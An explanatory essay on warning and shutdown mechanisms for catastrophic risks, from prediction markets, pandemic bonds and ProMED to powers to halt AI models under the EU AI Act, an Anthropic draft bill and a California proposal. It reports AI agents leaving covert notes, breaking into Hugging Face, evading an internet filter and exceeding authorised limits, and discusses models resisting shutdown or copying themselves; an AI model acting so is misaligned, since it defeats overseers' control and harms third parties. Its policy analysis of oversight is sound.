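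The case for such harsh measures rests largely on a premise in Extinction Bounties' *Background Assumptions about Frontier AI Development*, that aligning a superintelligence, or making it pursue human aims, is almost certainly impossible. Many researchers would dispute that, and even those who accept it would first have to persuade legislators to ban training that the leading companies now do openly. Bounties help find people who break such a ban secretly, so they make more sense for activities that are already illegal almost everywhere, such as making biological weapons.

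### Betting on disasters

Hanson also helped to design a prediction market for the Pentagon. In a typical prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 4 cents, the market's estimate of the probability is about 4 per cent. A trader who thinks the true figure is 10 per cent expects to gain 6 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes up the price. People with private information can influence the estimate this way without revealing who they are or what they know.

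Prediction markets work reasonably well for elections. Over five American presidential elections, a small market at the University of Iowa was closer to the result than the polls about three-quarters of the time.

The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market, due to open in October 2003, would have let people bet on political and military events in the Middle East. On 28 July that year, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan pointed to sample contracts on its website and denounced it as a market in terrorism and assassination. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before any trading had begun, so nobody knows whether it would have produced useful warnings.

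Prediction markets have a more basic problem with the worst events, because the winners may be unable to use their winnings. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, and a trader puts the probability at 10 per cent. If she thinks there is only an even chance that, after such a pandemic, she and the exchange would survive and money would still be worth having, the contract is worth at most 5 cents to her. A contract on human extinction is worth nothing to any buyer, however likely extinction is.

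Prices are also unreliable for rare events that people would survive. Suppose a disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 1 cent, which implies a chance ten times higher. A trader can push the price down by selling the contract, but she must set aside 99 cents for a year to cover the possible payment. Her expected profit is 0.9 cents, a return of less than 1 per cent. A savings account may pay more, so the error can persist. Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money traders set aside.

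A trader might also cause the event to profit from it. If he could buy contracts at 1 cent each, $100,000 would bring him $10 million after an attack. Low limits on bets remove most of that temptation, but they also leave an insider with little reason to trade. Insiders do seem to respond to larger sums. In January 2026 an anonymous account on the betting site Polymarket made more than $400,000 from bets that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, some placed shortly before American forces captured him. The price might have given a little warning to anyone watching it, including Maduro.

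Prediction markets make more sense for early signs of a catastrophe, such as how many people will catch bird flu by June, than for the catastrophe itself. Traders can collect on bets about early signs, and the results come soon enough to show which traders are reliable.

### Pandemic bonds

Nobody has to act when the price in a prediction market rises. The World Bank tried to solve this problem for disease outbreaks by writing the response into a contract. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries to fight the disease. Together with similar contracts called swaps, the bonds provided up to $425 million of cover.

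A coronavirus outbreak triggered a payout only if it had lasted at least 12 weeks and killed at least 250 people in eligible countries, with at least 20 deaths in a second country. Cases also had to be increasing, and some of the money would be paid only after 2,500 deaths. The World Bank chose conditions like these because investors wanted triggers that nobody could dispute.

On 17 April 2020, 11 weeks after the WHO declared an emergency, the outside firm that checked the figures confirmed that Covid-19 had met the conditions. The disease had killed about 140,000 people by then. The bonds and swaps paid $195.84 million, which the World Bank divided among 64 countries, about $3 million each.

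The bonds had already failed to pay for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, because very few of its more than 2,200 deaths occurred in a second country. A separate pool of donors' cash, which officials could release at their discretion, provided about $60 million. Payments triggered by a death count can only arrive after people have died. Officials with discretion over funds can act sooner, but this requires trusting their judgement.

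### Doctors, newspapers and ProMED

ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, has given earlier warnings with far less money. Since 1994 it has collected reports of outbreaks from doctors, vets, local newspapers and social media. Specialists check and comment on the reports before sending them to anyone who subscribes. If they cannot confirm a report, they can publish it as a request for information.

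On 10 February 2003 ProMED published a question from a retired US Navy doctor about rumours of deaths in Guangzhou, and Chinese officials acknowledged the outbreak of SARS the next day. In September 2012 ProMED carried the first public report of the virus that causes MERS, from Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist in Saudi Arabia. He says he lost his job because of the report. On 30 December 2019 ProMED asked for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, a day before the WHO began following up.

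These are ProMED's best cases, and such lists leave out the rumours that came to nothing. Still, a false alarm from ProMED usually leads only to a few telephone calls, so ProMED can reasonably publish many reports that later prove unimportant.

ProMED is hard to fund because its readers benefit whether or not they pay. In July 2023 its parent organisation, the International Society for Infectious Diseases, said it was short of funds and planned to charge for subscriptions. In August, 21 of ProMED's specialists suspended their work, complaining of unpaid stipends and a lack of consultation. The society was trying to raise about $1 million, less than 1 per cent of what the pandemic bonds and swaps paid out in 2020.

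### Watching AI from outside

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the British organisation Arcadia Impact, considers whether volunteers and independent analysts could do something similar for AI. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists, including cybersecurity staff, human rights investigators and people who track nuclear proliferation from public sources. They conclude that outsiders could detect some signs of AI systems acting beyond human control, but not in real time or with high confidence. The interviewees are anonymous, and some findings rest on only three of them.

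The most developed example in the study is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly and looks for deception or disobedience. Bollinger and colleagues say it has documented hundreds of incidents, but their expert adviser works at the same centre, so their assessment is not independent. Users are also more likely to post strange conversations than dull ones, and a few may invent them. Bollinger and colleagues give a related warning about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where people apparently ran or directed many of the accounts.

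The study appeared on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and said there were no confirmed cases of loss of control to test its methods on. The break-in supports the study's main reservation, because in May the agents were leaving notes on a service inside OpenAI, where no volunteer could have read them. The study acknowledges that companies are unlikely to share such records voluntarily and that only regulation will make them accessible in the long run.

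One proposal is for an international body that would monitor AI systems but not regulate them or manage emergencies. National governments, universities, campaign groups and individuals would all contribute evidence. AI safety institutes would link the body to AI companies, since the institutes already have some access to unreleased models. The body would treat small failures as possible signs of worse ones. It would need strong security, because anyone who wanted to evade it could learn a great deal from its files.

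Bollinger and colleagues want the body to take no money from AI companies, even through intermediaries such as donor-advised funds. They think it would need about $50 million over its first two to three years, mainly from charitable foundations. Companies could provide access to models and computing power under strict agreements, though a body that relied on a company's computers would be poorly placed to judge that company.

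The study acknowledges that foundations do not answer to voters and can change their minds quickly, and that those funding AI safety are mostly American or British and tend to share certain beliefs about the risk. It therefore recommends limiting the share of funding that may come from any one donor or region, with governments contributing through international organisations. With a cap of 20 per cent per donor, for example, the body would need at least five donors and could lose one without closing. One interviewee described the teams that detect fake videos as "hanging on by a thread", even though their field is more established.

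The case for independence is convincing because companies have so much influence over evaluators who need their permission. But $50 million may not buy much early warning while the best evidence stays inside the companies. ProMED works because sick people go to hospitals that the government does not entirely control. Until outsiders have some legal access to companies' records, an AI equivalent would mostly collect what users happen to notice.

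### Who has to respond to a tip

| Source of the warning | Who checks it | What happens if it is wrong | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower | SEC staff | Lying is a crime; the SEC can bar people who make three frivolous claims for awards | Nobody; the SEC chooses its cases |
| AI safety employee in California | The company or the Attorney General | The employee keeps the protection if the belief was reasonable | A large developer must send updates on internal reports; the Attorney General need not act |
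| Extinction bounty | A court | The accuser loses the cost of the case | The court, once there is a case |
| Prediction market | Other traders, by betting against it | The trader loses money | Nobody |
| Pandemic bonds | An outside firm, using official figures | The contract decides who bears the loss | Investors must pay |
| ProMED | Its specialists | ProMED publishes a correction | A government must reply if the WHO asks about the report |
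| Proposed AI monitoring body | Its analysts | It would lose credibility with donors and governments | Nobody |

International rules strengthen ProMED's position by requiring governments to send at least a first reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks them to verify an outbreak. Governments do not always meet this deadline. China took about two days to answer the WHO's question about Wuhan, but the delay was at least visible.

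AI has no equivalent. California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), but the office is free to ignore these reports. The state could require OES to acknowledge each credible public report and ask the developer for a reply within a day or two. This would cost little and would not require proof that the informant was right, but OES would need enough staff to sort through the reports.

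## From a warning to a decision to stop

Even if officials had to answer every credible tip, someone would still have to decide whether to stop anything. Governments have often received accurate warnings and failed at this step. In the months before February 2022, American intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its rough timing. They declassified much of what they knew, and the CIA director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that the policy response never matched the warning, though it is not obvious which response would have stopped Russia.

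### Why good warnings go unused

Alexander George and Jane Holl, two American scholars of foreign policy, studied this gap between warning and response in a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. They argued that better warnings do not necessarily make decisions easier. The earliest warnings leave the most time to act but are also the most ambiguous. Taking one seriously forces leaders to make a hard choice they could otherwise postpone, so they may prefer not to hear the warning.

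Leaders also doubt the people who warn them. Ministers hear warnings all the time, usually together with a request for money, so they learn to ask what the person warning them stands to gain. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer 2020) draws on research into conflicts from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. The people most likely to persuade decision-makers had a good track record, already knew the decision-makers and shared their broad political outlook. This makes it harder for a stranger with good evidence to be heard.

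Meyer also thinks many warnings are poor. Experts hedge, leave out the likely number of deaths, or fail to suggest anything a minister could do that day. One of the most successful warnings in his research described the humanitarian suffering and also explained how the conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters. He cautions that people writing after a disaster tend to overestimate how many clear warnings there were.

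Another obstacle is that prevention costs money now, while its benefits come later and may go unnoticed. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

Officials may also suffer more for a false alarm than for saying nothing. In 1976 a new swine flu killed an American soldier, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. A small number developed a paralysing illness, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. In 2009 critics accused the British government of overreacting to another swine flu. Meyer notes that many people still remembered this when Covid-19 arrived.

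Staying silent is safer for an official because most dangers do not materialise during one person's time in office. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, an official can ignore it for four years with a 96 per cent chance that it will not happen in that time. If she orders an expensive precaution, everyone will see the cost immediately.

### A rule for deciding when to intervene

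Under a simple rule, officials should intervene when the loss they expect to avert exceeds the cost of intervening, C. The expected averted loss is the probability of the disaster, p, times the size of the loss, L, times the share of that loss the intervention averts, r. Officials should therefore act when p × r × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / (r × L).

Suppose that pausing the training of an AI model would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a trillion-dollar loss. The pause is justified if the probability of the loss without it exceeds $1 billion divided by $500 billion, or 0.2 per cent. The decision depends just as much on the cost of the pause, the size of the loss and how much the pause reduces the risk as it does on that probability.

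| Cost of the pause | Share of harm averted | Possible loss | Pause if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | 2% |
| $1 billion | 5% | $1 trillion | 2% |
| $1 billion | 50% | $50 billion | 4% |

It is easy to overestimate the share of harm that a pause would avert. A pause does little good if engineers don't know how to fix the problem, or if a rival trains a similar model in the meantime.

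A developer worth $200 billion cannot lose more than that, so it would pay for the pause in the first row only if the probability exceeded 1 per cent. Between 0.2 and 1 per cent, the pause would happen only if somebody outside the company could order it.

### Where the rule breaks down

Often nobody knows the probability. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the trillion-dollar loss at 0.01 per cent and another at 5 per cent. An official who is 95 per cent sure that the first is right should act on an average of about 0.26 per cent, which is enough to justify the pause. The pause is justified only because of the higher estimate, which the official hardly believes. Anyone could then obtain a pause by making a frightening enough claim, so officials have to ask for the evidence behind an estimate before giving it any weight.

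The rule also does not account for the effect of repeated alarms. At a threshold of 0.2 per cent, about 499 of every 500 pauses would prove unnecessary even if every estimate was correct, and people might reasonably start ignoring alarms long before the 500th.

This loss of credibility is part of the cost of a pause. Suppose that a false alarm makes officials 2 percentage points less likely to act on the next genuine warning, when acting would avert $500 billion of harm. If the chance that such a warning will ever come is one in ten, the false alarm adds $1 billion of expected damage. That raises the total cost of the pause to about $2 billion and the threshold to about 0.4 per cent.

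Irreversible measures need a different calculation because waiting may be better than either acting now or doing nothing. Suppose that permanently destroying a model would cost $4 billion and halve a 1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar loss. Under the rule, destroying the model is justified because the expected benefit is $5 billion. But if a $100 million study could first show whether the danger was real, the owner would have a 99 per cent chance of keeping the model. Studying first would save nearly $4 billion on average, as long as the disaster did not happen during the study. A temporary pause would allow time for such a study, and officials could lift it if they were wrong.

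### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid monitors avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on their thresholds in advance. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, notifies governments when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. A separate group of space agencies, which advises on missions to deflect asteroids, starts planning when the chance exceeds 1 per cent, the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years. Preparations on the ground begin only when the chance exceeds 10 per cent, the object is larger than 20 metres and the impact would come within 20 years.

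On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably between 40 and 90 metres across. It could have devastated a city, though not civilisation. Astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date in 2025 | NASA's estimate of the chance of impact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | The warning network issued a notification, which the UN's space office passed to governments |
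| Early February | About 2% | The mission-planning group met in Vienna and decided to keep watching before recommending anything |
| 18 February | 3.1%, the highest for any object of this size | Observatories continued tracking it |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The asteroid no longer met any of the thresholds |

The estimated chance of an impact rose because new observations had narrowed the asteroid's possible paths, not because the asteroid had become more dangerous. Suppose the asteroid could cross anywhere on a line 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth somewhere on the line. The chance of an impact is then about 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. If another observation then shows that the Earth is off the line, the chance falls almost to zero. Most asteroids that first look threatening follow this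 pattern, so the agencies had good reason not to rush.

The thresholds worked well because they took account of how much each response demanded. A notification takes little effort, so it required only a 1 per cent chance. Nobody had to argue in January about whether 1.3 per cent was worth mentioning, and no official had to take personal responsibility for a false alarm. But the case tested only the decision to warn, since the danger disappeared before anyone had to decide whether to launch a spacecraft.

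Institutions that monitor AI cannot calculate the chance of a disaster from the laws of motion, but they could agree in advance how to respond to particular events. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall by a fixed amount. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the main share index halts trading for 15 minutes, without anyone having to prove that a crash is coming.

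In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a public register of such plans. Officials would describe scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside servers but does not improve itself. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would then each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Companies have reason to resist, because fixed triggers reduce their managers' freedom to bargain and change course. Even a register without penalties would be useful, since participants could discover before an emergency that each expected someone else to act.

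### Who can stop an AI system today

So far, the developers themselves have made most of the decisions to stop. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August 2026. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and soon paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to press reports.

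These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept real losses over incidents far smaller than a catastrophe. But the companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, and competition may make them less willing to stop next time. According to Mengesha, developers' safety policies firmly commit them to halt when safeguards are missing. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment, so that it might continue if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

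The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a company that refuses. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

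This is the clearest public power to stop a frontier model, but it mainly covers products on the European market. It probably would not cover a research prototype that a company used only internally in California, like the one responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. A company could also withdraw a model in Europe and keep running it elsewhere. The article of the law that grants the power sets out no emergency procedure, so the Commission may be better at removing a model with known faults than at stopping an incident in progress.

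No American federal agency has a general power to halt a model because it might cause a catastrophe. The White House's suspension of an Anthropic model under export controls, which Accascina described, shows that the government can use existing powers for this purpose. But Congress wrote those controls to keep technology from foreigners, and they are a poor guide to whether a model is safe to run in the United States. Lawsuits usually come after the damage. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

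### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, would create a federal power to stop AI models. It would cover only companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review these companies. They would have to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill to the department within 72 hours of finding it.

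The government could then block the model's release or use, but only under the narrow conditions described in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

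Critics object to these limits and to the evaluators' possible dependence on the companies. The bill requires only a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths before the government can act, though Truthout's headline, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, could suggest that 50 people must die first. The article's better point is that developers might pay the evaluators, whose findings would start the process. It also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had argued before the bill leaked that companies will not fix dangerous problems unless the law changes their incentives.

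Anthropic defended the bill as a set of sensible policies it had openly promoted since June. There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because otherwise an administration could shut down the products of a company it dislikes. Courts can also be quick, since a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, before hearing the other side. The order can last up to 14 days.

The 72-hour reporting deadline could cause a longer delay than the court. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board on 8 July 2026. An evaluator who immediately understood the danger could still have met the deadline by reporting it on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began.

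The standard of proof is a bigger problem. American courts normally require anyone seeking an injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that a possibility of harm is not enough. A 1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar loss is five times the threshold in the first example above, yet few judges would call the loss likely. Unless the bill tells judges to weigh the size of the harm as well as its probability, they might refuse to halt a model when a pause would be most valuable.

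### California's emergency powers

California's proposal would let officials act before the court reviews their decision. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made the largest developers accept outside safety audits and build a way to shut their models down. He changed his mind after the break-ins of 2026, and in September he ordered state agencies to recommend similar measures, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He presented the resulting report on 18 November.

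The report recommends letting officials halt a model when they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) would investigate after every order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

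Suppose that shutting down a model costs $100 million a day and a court needs two days to correct a mistaken order, so each mistake costs $200 million. If waiting those two days in a real emergency would lose the chance to prevent $500 billion of harm, acting before the court rules is worthwhile even if only one order in 2,500 is right. These figures are invented and leave out the harm to customers, such as a hospital whose software stops working, but they show why emergency orders usually take effect before an appeal.

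Developers would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist or copy itself elsewhere, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. These plans matter because a legal power to stop is useless if nobody can carry out the order. According to the report, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and a complete shutdown would be a last resort.

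The other recommendations would help officials decide when to use the power. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them work itself. At a hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

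None of this is law yet. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Lawmakers were due to return to Sacramento on 7 December. Anthropic's federal bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so even if California kept its power to stop a model, it might lose some of the information needed to use that power.

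| Who decides | What they can halt | What they need first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anything on computers it controls | Its own decision | Pressure from rivals and investors |
| European Commission | A model's availability in the EU | A breach of the rules or a serious, substantiated risk | Models used only internally; use outside Europe |
| US federal government today | Some exports and unlawful conduct | Depends on the law it uses | No general power over dangerous models |
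| Anthropic's draft bill | A model's release or use | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge | High standard of proof |
| California's proposal | Training, agents and access to a model | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious loss of control | Copies on independent servers |

### Should the body that detects danger also stop it?

California would give OES a large part in both detection and response. The argument for combining the two roles is that each handover takes time and loses information. The person who found the problem usually understands it best, and companies are more likely to answer questions from an official who can shut them down.

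The Office of Financial Research, a part of the US Treasury that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, can collect data from financial companies, by subpoena if necessary, but cannot order them to take less risk. In 2013 it published a report warning that investors might suddenly pull their money out of investment funds, which would then have to sell assets at falling prices. Fund managers and some regulators attacked the report, and some of their criticism was justified because its data had gaps. A council of regulators could have placed large fund managers under stricter supervision but never did. In March 2020 investors rushed to withdraw money from several kinds of funds, and the Federal Reserve had to intervene.

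The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the best argument for keeping the power to investigate separate from the power to order changes. It investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order an airline or a regulator to make them. In 1988 it recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems for certain aircraft cargo holds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could have required them, decided they weren't worth the cost. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida and killed all 110 people on board.

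If the NTSB had been able to order the change, it might have saved those people. But if it had been responsible for the FAA's decision, it would have had to investigate its own mistake. Because the agencies were separate, the NTSB could publicly blame the FAA, which then required the systems.

An organisation with both the data and the power to act can still fail to notice a danger. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners there had come within one nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation, more than 15,000 times in about three years. The FAA had the records of these encounters and the power to close the helicopter route, but did not recognise the pattern.

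A monitor that must also decide whether to order a shutdown may delay its warning until it is ready to defend that decision. People also tell such a monitor less, as aviation's confidential reporting system shows. So it seems better to separate the two tasks but require the decision-maker to respond to the monitor's warnings. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply to an NTSB recommendation and must give reasons for refusing it. For a dangerous AI model, the deadline would have to be hours. The monitor could also have a limited power to impose a pause of a day or two while another body decides whether to extend it.

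### When officials abuse the power to stop

Officials with the power to stop an activity can use it against people they dislike. In September 1972 President Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included his supporters challenged the licences of two Florida stations owned by the newspaper's company. The challenges failed and the stations stayed on the air, but the company spent more than $1 million on lawyers.

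An AI developer would be even more vulnerable to a threat like this. An official could hint at a shutdown just before the company sold shares, or offer not to order one if the company removed a safeguard. A competitor might supply misleading evidence to try to get a rival's model suspended. Officials could also abuse the power by not using it against a company they favoured.

A right of appeal helps most when judges can see the technical evidence and appoint their own experts. Otherwise they may defer to the government, as judges on the FISA court did when they saw only the government's account. Speed also matters, because a developer may lose its customers before it wins its case.

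Time limits require officials to justify extending an emergency order. An order might expire after 14 days unless a court extended it on new evidence. A time limit is much weaker if the official who issued the order can also renew it. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

Published reasons let outsiders compare how officials treat different companies. Within a day, the authority could name the model, the legal ground and the kind of danger, and give the details of a weapon or a security flaw only to the court. It should also publish its reasons when it refuses to act. If evaluators recommended a pause and officials rejected it, a short public notice would make inaction riskier for those officials. Without the notice, they would have a good chance of leaving office before anything went wrong.
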